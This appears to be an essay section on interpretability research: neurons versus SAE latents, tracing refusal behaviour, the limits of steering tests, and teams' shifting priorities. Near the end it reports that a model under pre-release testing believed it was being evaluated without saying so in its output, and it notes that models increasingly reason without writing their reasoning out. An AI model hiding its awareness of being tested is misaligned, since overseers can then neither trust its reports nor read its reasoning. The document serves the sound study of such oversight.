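### Can people understand the neurons?

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret even though the model uses them. This is largely why researchers turned to SAEs. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that the field misread this evidence. He estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that another 7% have two related ones. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis,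 and the estimate depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

Part of the disagreement arises because people look at what makes a neuron fire and ignore what it adds. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in one about who wrote the Gospel of John. The neuron makes "John" more likely in both, though the inputs have little in common. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. By the same reasoning, a neuron that fires on medical, legal and violent requests could still have a single function in refusal.

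In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how many neurons a model needs. They used a Qwen model that sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. When they set the weakest 92% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

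Many neurons can still remain. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the loss to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 38% in the smallest model to 22% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Nobody could examine that many neurons to explain one refusal. The subject–verb circuits were much smaller because they only had to reproduce one specific preference, so a neuron-based study of refusal would need an equally specific target, such as the score along a refusal direction just before the reply.

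With that target, neurons could provide an independent check on an SAE. Researchers can use the sum above to list the neurons that contribute most to a refusal latent's direction on refused prompts. If the same neurons contribute on over-refusals, and what they add to the stream makes sense for declining a request, the latent probably reflects something the model computes. If thousands of neurons contribute tiny amounts with no common theme, the latent might be just a convenient summary, although the model could also represent refusal in that distributed way.

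Replacing latents with neurons would bring no obvious gain in accuracy. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods.

### What imperfect units are good for

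SAE latents are far from unique, complete and atomic, but many uses do not require them to be. Suppose that adding a latent's direction at a natural strength makes a model refuse more often, that adding comparable control directions does not, and that the result holds on new prompts. Then that direction influences refusal in that model, even if other SAEs lack this latent or have different ones that also affect refusal.

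An SAE lists only some of a model's features, and the list changes with the seed. It therefore cannot be used to verify, for instance, that a model will never lie, as some researchers hoped to do once SAEs listed every feature. It also cannot establish that a model has only one mechanism for refusing, or that it has none for a particular topic. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activation space but should not be mistaken for an exhaustive list.

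The alternatives to an SAE also involve arbitrary choices, because the residual stream has no privileged basis and anyone reading it has to choose directions. The difference-in-means direction depends on the prompts, and a raw probe's direction depends on the labels. An SAE's directions depend on the seed and the training text but not on labels, so an SAE can produce candidate features that nobody was looking for. A candidate can be useful even if its latent is neither unique nor atomic.

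Causal tests also have limits. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is added. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards one task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated one. Hewitt searched for vectors with these effects, so directions taken from an SAE may behave more predictably. But a successful steering test at one strength is evidently not enough to establish what a vector represents. This is another reason to test a refusal direction at several strengths. A direction that combines several latents also needs its own test, even if each latent has passed separately.

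### Anthropic's change of priorities

Much of the interest in whether latents are the model's real units came from the ambition to explain a whole model by breaking it into understandable parts. Anthropic's interpretability team, which did much of the early work on SAEs for language models, pursued this aim for years. Its priorities shifted over the year to December 2026, and Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at other levels of detail.

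Lindsey's reasons concern current needs more than SAEs. AI systems have misbehaved in real use, and investigators want to know why. Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Google DeepMind's team, described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier.

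The two decisions make it less likely that these teams will soon produce a complete dictionary in which one could look up refusal, but they don't show that latents are useless. In June 2026, a post in Anthropic's research updates still called SAEs "a valuable tool" and introduced the turn-averaged version.

Anthropic is also developing tools that don't use a dictionary of latents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. A description can express a combination such as "a medical question that sounds dangerous" without needing a latent for it. During tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions helped reveal cases in which the model believed it was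 being evaluated but its output did not mention this.

The training, like SAE training, rewards accurate reconstruction. It does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so a description of a coming refusal needs the same kind of check as a latent's label. If the description for a harmless gardening question mentions poison just before the model declines, researchers can reword the question to avoid that association and see whether the model answers. They can use the same test for an SAE latent labelled "poison".
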